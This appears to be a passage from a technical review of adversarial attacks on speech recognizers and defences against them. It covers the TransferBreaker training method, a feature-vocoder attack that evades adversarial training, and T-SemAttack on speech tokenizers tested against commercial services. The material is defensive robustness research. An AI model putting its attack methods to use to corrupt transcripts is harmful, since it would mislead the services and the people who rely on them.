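Noise training is worth doing for ordinary accuracy, since it reduced the first CRDNN model's WER on noisy speech from 19.5% to 11.5%. But it adds little protection against an attacker who has the weights. Random noise almost never points along the gradient, so the training data rarely includes the kind of perturbations an attacker would choose. The test did not include transferred attacks, where a small gain in robustness might matter more.

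### Speaker recognition

Adversarial training is easier to apply to speaker recognition, because the system outputs one identity per recording instead of a sentence, so the inner step only has to raise the loss for a single label, much as in image classification. *Adversarial attack and defense strategies for deep speaker recognition systems* (Jati, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) compared several attacks and defences on such a system, and Joshi and colleagues cite it as an example of adversarial training. Pal, Jati and colleagues proposed a variant, hybrid adversarial training, the same year. Success with speaker recognition would not show that the method works equally well for transcription, where a model has to get every word right.

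## How adversarially trained recognizers fare against transferred attacks

When a company fine-tunes a public base model, an attacker will probably use that base model as the substitute. *TransferBreaker* therefore directs adversarial training at the base model's weaknesses, and reports far fewer errors than with standard adversarial training. The protection weakens when the attacker trains a substitute in the same way. It may not extend to attacks that do more than add faint noise, since one such attack from 2026 defeated four adversarially trained versions of Whisper. The defence also reduces accuracy on clean speech.

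### Training against the base model

Standard adversarial training attacks the current version of the model at every step. The main idea in *TransferBreaker* is to attack a frozen copy of the public base model instead, and to train the private model to transcribe the resulting audio correctly:

min over θ of E [ L(f_θ(x + δ_base), y) ]

Here δ_base is the perturbation that most raises the base model's loss, and θ is the private model's weights. When δ_base is small, it raises the private model's loss by roughly ε · (g · u), where g is the private model's gradient and u is the direction that raises the base model's loss fastest. In standard adversarial training, the term is instead ε · ‖g‖₁, which is large if the private model is sensitive to any small change, whereas ε · (g · u) is large only if it is sensitive to the changes that raise the base model's loss. The private model can therefore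 keep large gradients, as long as they point away from the base model's.

This is an easier goal, and the results suggest that it suits speech better. Across nine combinations of three models and three languages, training on base-model perturbations gave an average WER of 27.3% under attacks made on the base model, compared with 42.6% for standard adversarial training. It also gave a lower WER on clean speech, 18.9% compared with 21.2%.

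Extending standard training helped Whisper-medium in Polish much less than adversarial training did. Doubling standard training from four epochs to eight lowered the model's word error rate on attacked speech only from 44.0% to 41.5%, while four epochs of training on base-model perturbations brought it to 22.4%.

### Mixed gradients and steadier representations

An attacker who knows about this defence can copy it by training a substitute from the same base model on base-model perturbations. This training removes many of the base model's weaknesses. The attacker can then use the substitute's gradients to find the weaknesses that remain, some of which the private model probably shares. This kind of attack caused an average WER of 56.7% in Polish and Portuguese against a model trained only on base-model perturbations.

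The full method therefore uses a second kind of training perturbation, made with gradients from both models. At step j of n, the attack follows

(1 − w) · g_b / ‖g_b‖₁ + w · g_t / ‖g_t‖₁, with w = 0.5 · j / n

where g_b is the base model's gradient and g_t is the private model's. Dividing each by its total size stops the model with larger gradients from dominating. With ten steps, the private model's share rises from 5% to 50%. The result should fool both models, so training concentrates on weaknesses that survive fine-tuning, which an attacker's substitute is likely to inherit too.

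The software chooses at random between the two kinds of perturbation. Using both every time raised Whisper-medium's training time from 20.8 to 40.5 hours and lowered its word error rate under attack by only 0.4 points.

The last addition concerns the encoder. The researchers noticed that the recordings with the most wrong characters were often those whose encoder output the perturbation had moved furthest. They added a penalty on this movement:

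(1/d) · ‖h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x)‖²

Here h_t is the private encoder's output for the perturbed recording, h_b is the frozen base encoder's output for the clean one, and d is the number of values in each. Freezing the base encoder prevents a useless solution in which both encoders bring the penalty to zero by producing the same output for every recording.

For Whisper-medium in Polish, the penalty lowered the word error rate (WER) under attack from 28.4% to 24.2%. Comparing the private model's output on perturbed audio with its output on clean audio, which was held fixed during each update, lowered the WER only to 26.6%.

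### Results against attacks on the base model

The researchers trained all versions with perturbations at an SNR of 22 dB and tested them at 27 dB, so the training perturbations had about three times as much power as the test ones. The table shows averages over four models and three languages.

| Training | WER, clean | WER, attack made on the base model |
|---|---|---|
| None (the public base model) | 24.5% | 136.0% |
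| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| Full method | 18.9% | 27.8% |

With the full method, the attack adds about 9 points to the clean WER, compared with 76 points after ordinary fine-tuning. Errors remain, especially in Arabic, where the defended models average 37.6% WER under attack, though their WER on clean Arabic speech is already 26.9%. The character error rate across all three languages fell from 48.3% to 9.0%, so many of the remaining word errors involve only a few wrong characters.

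The method also worked with little training data. The researchers had only about two and a half hours of speech each for Finnish and Vietnamese, which they supplemented with altered copies. Whisper-medium's WER under attack fell from 96.3% to 26.0% in Finnish and from 94.3% to 34.6% in Vietnamese, while its WER on clean audio rose by less than two points in both languages.

A weak test attack could have produced these results, so the researchers also tried seven others. The best of them randomly shifted, stretched or filtered the audio at each step to make the perturbation depend less on details of the base model. For each of six combinations of model and language, the WER under the strongest attack was 1.4 to 3.6 points higher than under the main one. The averages in the table therefore slightly overstate robustness, but the advantage over standard adversarial training is much larger than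 this difference.

Adversarial training takes longer than ordinary fine-tuning, but a small company could still do it. Ordinary fine-tuning of Whisper-medium for four epochs on 30 hours of Polish speech took about 1.7 hours on one consumer graphics card. Standard adversarial training took 11.6 hours, and the full method took 20.8. The full method took 7.2 hours for the smaller wav2vec 2.0. The finished recognizer runs as fast as an ordinary one.

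### An attacker who copies the defence

To simulate an informed attacker, the researchers trained a substitute model with the full method on a different collection of audiobook speech. Perturbations made on this substitute caused a WER of 37.2% to 48.9% on the defended Polish and Portuguese models. The attacker still sent no queries and had none of the company's data.

The appendices extend this to attackers who know more. The averages below cover four defended models, the versions of Whisper-medium and wav2vec 2.0 in both languages. Their average WER on clean speech is 17.0%.

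| What the attacker has | WER of the defended model |
|---|---|
| The public base model | 25.9% |
| The training method as well, with other data | 44.6% |
| The training method and the company's training data | 49.1% |
| The private model's weights | 57.8% |

Copying the method helps the attacker more than anything else in the table. It moves the WER about two-thirds of the way from the clean value to the white-box result. For Whisper-medium, copying should take less than a day on one graphics card, about as long as the company's own training, and require some transcribed speech in the right language. Having the company's private recordings as well adds less than 5 points.

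Attacks built on a substitute model caused about 8 to 9 points fewer errors than attacks built on the private model itself, even when the substitute was trained on the same data and differed only in its random seed. Keeping the weights secret therefore still helps somewhat after the method and the data have leaked. Combining six versions of the substitute saved during training made the attack only about 2 points stronger than using a single substitute, and took roughly twelve times the computation.

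The full method is hardly better than standard adversarial training against these stronger attackers. Under the informed attack, it averaged 43.1%, compared with 45.0% for standard training. The researchers did not repeat the training runs, so this 1.9-point gap could be chance. When the attacker had the model's weights, the two methods differed by no more than 0.6 points in every test. The full method's clear advantage is against an attacker who uses the public base model unmodified.

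The full method is still useful. It makes the simplest attack on a fine-tuned recognizer, which requires only a download, far less effective, without making the recognizer noticeably weaker against better attackers. It also roughly halves the WER under an informed attack compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

The researchers did not test targeted attacks on the defended models either. They point out that a recognizer guaranteed to output the correct transcript couldn't output an attacker's command, but their method offers no such guarantee.

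### An attack that changes the speech instead of adding noise

Adversarial training protects against the perturbations that its inner step searches. That step usually lets each audio sample change by at most ε. This limit allows many kinds of faint noise but excludes most of the ways to change a recording without changing how it sounds. For example, flipping the sign of every sample makes no audible difference to nearly all listeners, yet the difference between the two waveforms has four times the power of the speech, an SNR of −6 dB.

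Liao and colleagues exploit this gap. Their attack passes the recording through WavLM, a public self-supervised model that represents speech as a sequence of feature vectors. The attacker changes these features by at most 10% of their overall size, and a vocoder turns them back into audio. The attacker feeds the new audio to an undefended Whisper-small, computes how the loss depends on the features, and adjusts them again, repeating the process for 50 rounds. Two penalties discourage jumps between neighbouring features and extra energy at high frequencies.

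The vocoder builds a new waveform, so its samples can differ from the original by far more than ε even when the words and voice sound the same. Adversarial training searches for attacks close to the original waveform and makes the loss flatter there. The vocoder's output can be far outside that region.

Liao and colleagues tested the attack on four adversarially trained versions of Whisper-small and on four defences that process the input without retraining the model. The table below includes two of those input defences, WaveGuard and AudioPure. WaveGuard applies lossy transformations, such as reducing the sampling rate and restoring it. AudioPure adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy audio into clean speech. The researchers generated every attack on the undefended Whisper-small, so the attacks on the defended versions are transferred.

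| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained (four versions) | WaveGuard | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7% to 5.9% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Projected gradient descent | 61.1% | 8.1% to 9.8% | 15.5% | 8.4% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8% | 30.3% to 39.1% | 55.4% | 42.4% |
| Muting sound | 99.5% | 5.9% to 6.1% | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| Feature-vocoder attack | 75.4% | 67.2% to 71.3% | 57.0% | 70.9% |

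Adversarial training worked very well against some of these attacks. It made the muting sound almost ineffective and reduced the damage from projected gradient descent to a few points, even though that attack could change each sample by up to 0.02, which is plainly audible. VMI-FGSM, which averages gradients from points around the current recording to improve transfer, was the strongest attack that works directly on the waveform.

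On the version trained with the ordinary loss, projected gradient descent caused a WER of 8.69% and VMI-FGSM caused 30.29%. The feature-vocoder attack caused a WER of 71.26%, nearly as high as with no defence, so testing with only the waveform attacks would have made this recognizer look safer than it was.

Resynthesis alone does little harm to recognition. When the researchers removed the term that attacks the recognizer but kept the vocoder, the WER was 6.6%. Ten volunteers transcribed the attacked recordings with a WER of 5.47% and judged 86% of the pairs of original and altered recordings indistinguishable.

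In a small loudspeaker test with 100 sentences recorded on smartphones, the attack caused a word error rate of 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for clean speech. The attack can therefore still work after loudspeaker playback in at least one indoor setup.

The substitute had the same architecture as the defended models, which favours the attacker. Transfer to other recognizers was weaker but still serious. Undefended versions of Whisper-large, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 had WERs of 53%, 40% and 42%. The last two are self-supervised models like WavLM, so changes to WavLM's features may affect them more than they would affect an unrelated recognizer. The researchers tested no commercial services.

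The paper also doesn't report the bound used to train the defended models, so it is unclear whether VMI-FGSM stayed within it. The Mandarin results need checking before anyone relies on them. For VMI-FGSM, seven of the eight Mandarin error rates under defence equal the corresponding English rates multiplied by 1.032, to within 0.01 points, which would be a strange coincidence if the two sets were measured separately.

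A developer could respond by adding vocoder attacks to training. Generating one takes about ten seconds on a single graphics card, so 30,000 recordings would take about 83 hours for each pass through the data, or less with fewer rounds. But an attacker could then switch to another vocoder or another way of altering speech. To cover them all, the developer would need a bound based on what people can hear, and researchers haven't agreed on one.

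### Attacks on speech tokenizers

Recognizers that use a large language model as the decoder have a different weakness. They need a front end, often called a speech tokenizer, to turn sound into the vectors or discrete tokens that the language model takes as input. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, attack only this front end, using T-SemAttack, which needs neither a transcript nor a decoder.

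The attacker runs a recording through one public tokenizer, the encoders of HuBERT and Whisper, and a simple description of the spectrum (MFCCs). Over 500 steps, the attack changes the waveform to make all four outputs as different as possible from the originals, while hiding as much of the change as it can under louder sounds. The researchers tested the altered audio on three commercial services, using 200 English and 200 Mandarin recordings.

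| Service | English, clean | English, random noise | English, attacked | Mandarin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iFlytek | 1.9% | 3.5% | 71.7% | 19.2% |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 3.0% | 2.7% | 29.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini-transcribe (OpenAI) | 1.9% | 9.8% | 49.5% | 60.1% |

The random noise was slightly stronger than the attack, so volume doesn't explain the errors. The services' robustness also depended on the language, with Doubao barely affected in Mandarin.

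The perturbations are easy to hear, with an SNR of about 17.6 dB. On a scale from 0 to 5, twenty listeners rated the audio quality at 3.0 and the intelligibility of the words at 4.3. Zhang and colleagues compare the noise to that of a café or a street and do not claim that it is imperceptible. T-SemAttack therefore only partly fits the definition of adversarial audio, though it would suit a speaker who only wants to spoil a transcript.

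The perturbation's effect grows as it passes through the tokenizer. In one attacked tokenizer, the perturbation was about 15% of the size of the original waveform, but by the same measure it changed the spectrogram by 77% and the encoder's output by 152%. Almost every discrete token changed. Random noise of equal power also changed over half the tokens but harmed recognition much less, so the harm depends on how far the underlying representation moves.

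To reduce this movement, Zhang and colleagues trained a tokenizer called ROSETok. It first learned, from about 96,700 hours of speech with random noise, to match the output of Whisper's encoder for the clean recording. This resembles the encoder penalty in *TransferBreaker*, with a fixed model and clean speech as the reference. They then fine-tuned ROSETok on 2,000 recordings altered by T-SemAttack.

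In the test, a small language model attached to the tokenizer had to identify what a spoken command was for. Under attack, the score was 62.4 out of 100 after noise training and 77.9 after fine-tuning on the attack, while the best competing tokenizer scored 35.0. The fine-tuning lowered the score on clean speech from 93.0 to 92.7.

This is a good result with little loss, but the test was favourable. The attack was the same in training and testing, and the researchers did not build one against ROSETok itself. In *TransferBreaker*, models trained only on base-model perturbations also did well at first, with an average WER of 23.0% across six combinations of model and language, but an informed attacker raised it to 56.7%. Identifying commands is also easier than transcribing every word, so the scores don't show what WER a recognizer built on ROSETok would have.

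### Cleaning the audio first

Input cleaning, unlike adversarial training, does not require retraining the recognizer, but its effectiveness varied greatly between attacks. AudioPure, one such method, worked about as well as adversarial training against projected gradient descent on Whisper-small but barely affected the feature-vocoder attack. The vocoder's output resembles ordinary speech and contains little noise, so this result makes sense if AudioPure mainly removes noise.

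AudioPure did much better against T-SemAttack, which adds noise. On the open recognizer VibeVoice-ASR, it lowered the word error rate from 103.9% to 21.6%. Three transformations from WaveGuard left the rate between 55.8% and 73.4%, and two ordinary denoisers left it at 37.8% and 42.9%.

*TransferBreaker* also tests two other cleaning methods on a Whisper-medium model with ordinary fine-tuning, using attacks made on the base model. In Portuguese, a diffusion-based purifier lowered WER under attack from 83.6% to 54.4% but raised clean WER from 12.5% to 29.4%. With a standard speech denoiser, WER was 62.5% under attack and 14.2% on clean speech. The full training method did better than the purifier on both measures, with 21.7% under attack and 15.1% on clean speech. Compared with the denoiser, its WER was 40.8 points lower under attack and 0.9 points higher on clean speech.

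The attackers in all of these tests made their audio without accounting for the cleaning step. An attacker who can also compute gradients through that step may do much better. Żelasko and colleagues found this in 2021 with a vocoder that initially seemed to protect DeepSpeech 2.

### The cost on clean speech

Most recordings that reach a recognizer are harmless, so even a small loss of accuracy on clean speech can outweigh a large gain under attack. In *TransferBreaker*, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the word error rate on clean speech from 24.5% to 16.4%, an improvement of 8.1 points. The full method lost 2.5 points of that improvement, and standard adversarial training lost 3.9, nearly half.

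Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If every error matters equally, the full method produces fewer errors overall once about 3.7% of recordings contain an attack crafted against the base model. For standard adversarial training, the threshold is about 7.3%. An informed attacker raises the full method's threshold to around 6%, based on the Polish and Portuguese results.

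Few services are likely to be attacked that often. But attackers choose which recordings to corrupt, so a company may accept slightly less accurate transcription overall to keep a few important transcripts usable. This makes more sense for a system that monitors bank calls than for a note-taking app.

Giving the adversarial loss more weight in training doesn't necessarily give more protection. For Whisper-medium in Polish, raising the weight from 4 to 6 increased the clean WER from 12.0% to 13.2% and the attacked WER from 24.2% to 24.8%. Lowering the weight to 2 gave a clean WER of 11.5% and an attacked WER of 25.9%.

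The comparison changes when recordings are noisy or compressed. With background chatter added at 15 dB, the defended versions of wav2vec 2.0 and MMS-1B made fewer errors than the ordinarily fine-tuned ones, and the defended Whisper-medium did almost as well as its counterpart, with a WER of 13.2% against 12.9%. On audio compressed as in a mobile phone call, all three defended models were more accurate. Whisper-medium's WER was 15.6% with the defence and 17.8% without it, so a company that mostly transcribes such calls might use the full method even if it expects no attacks.
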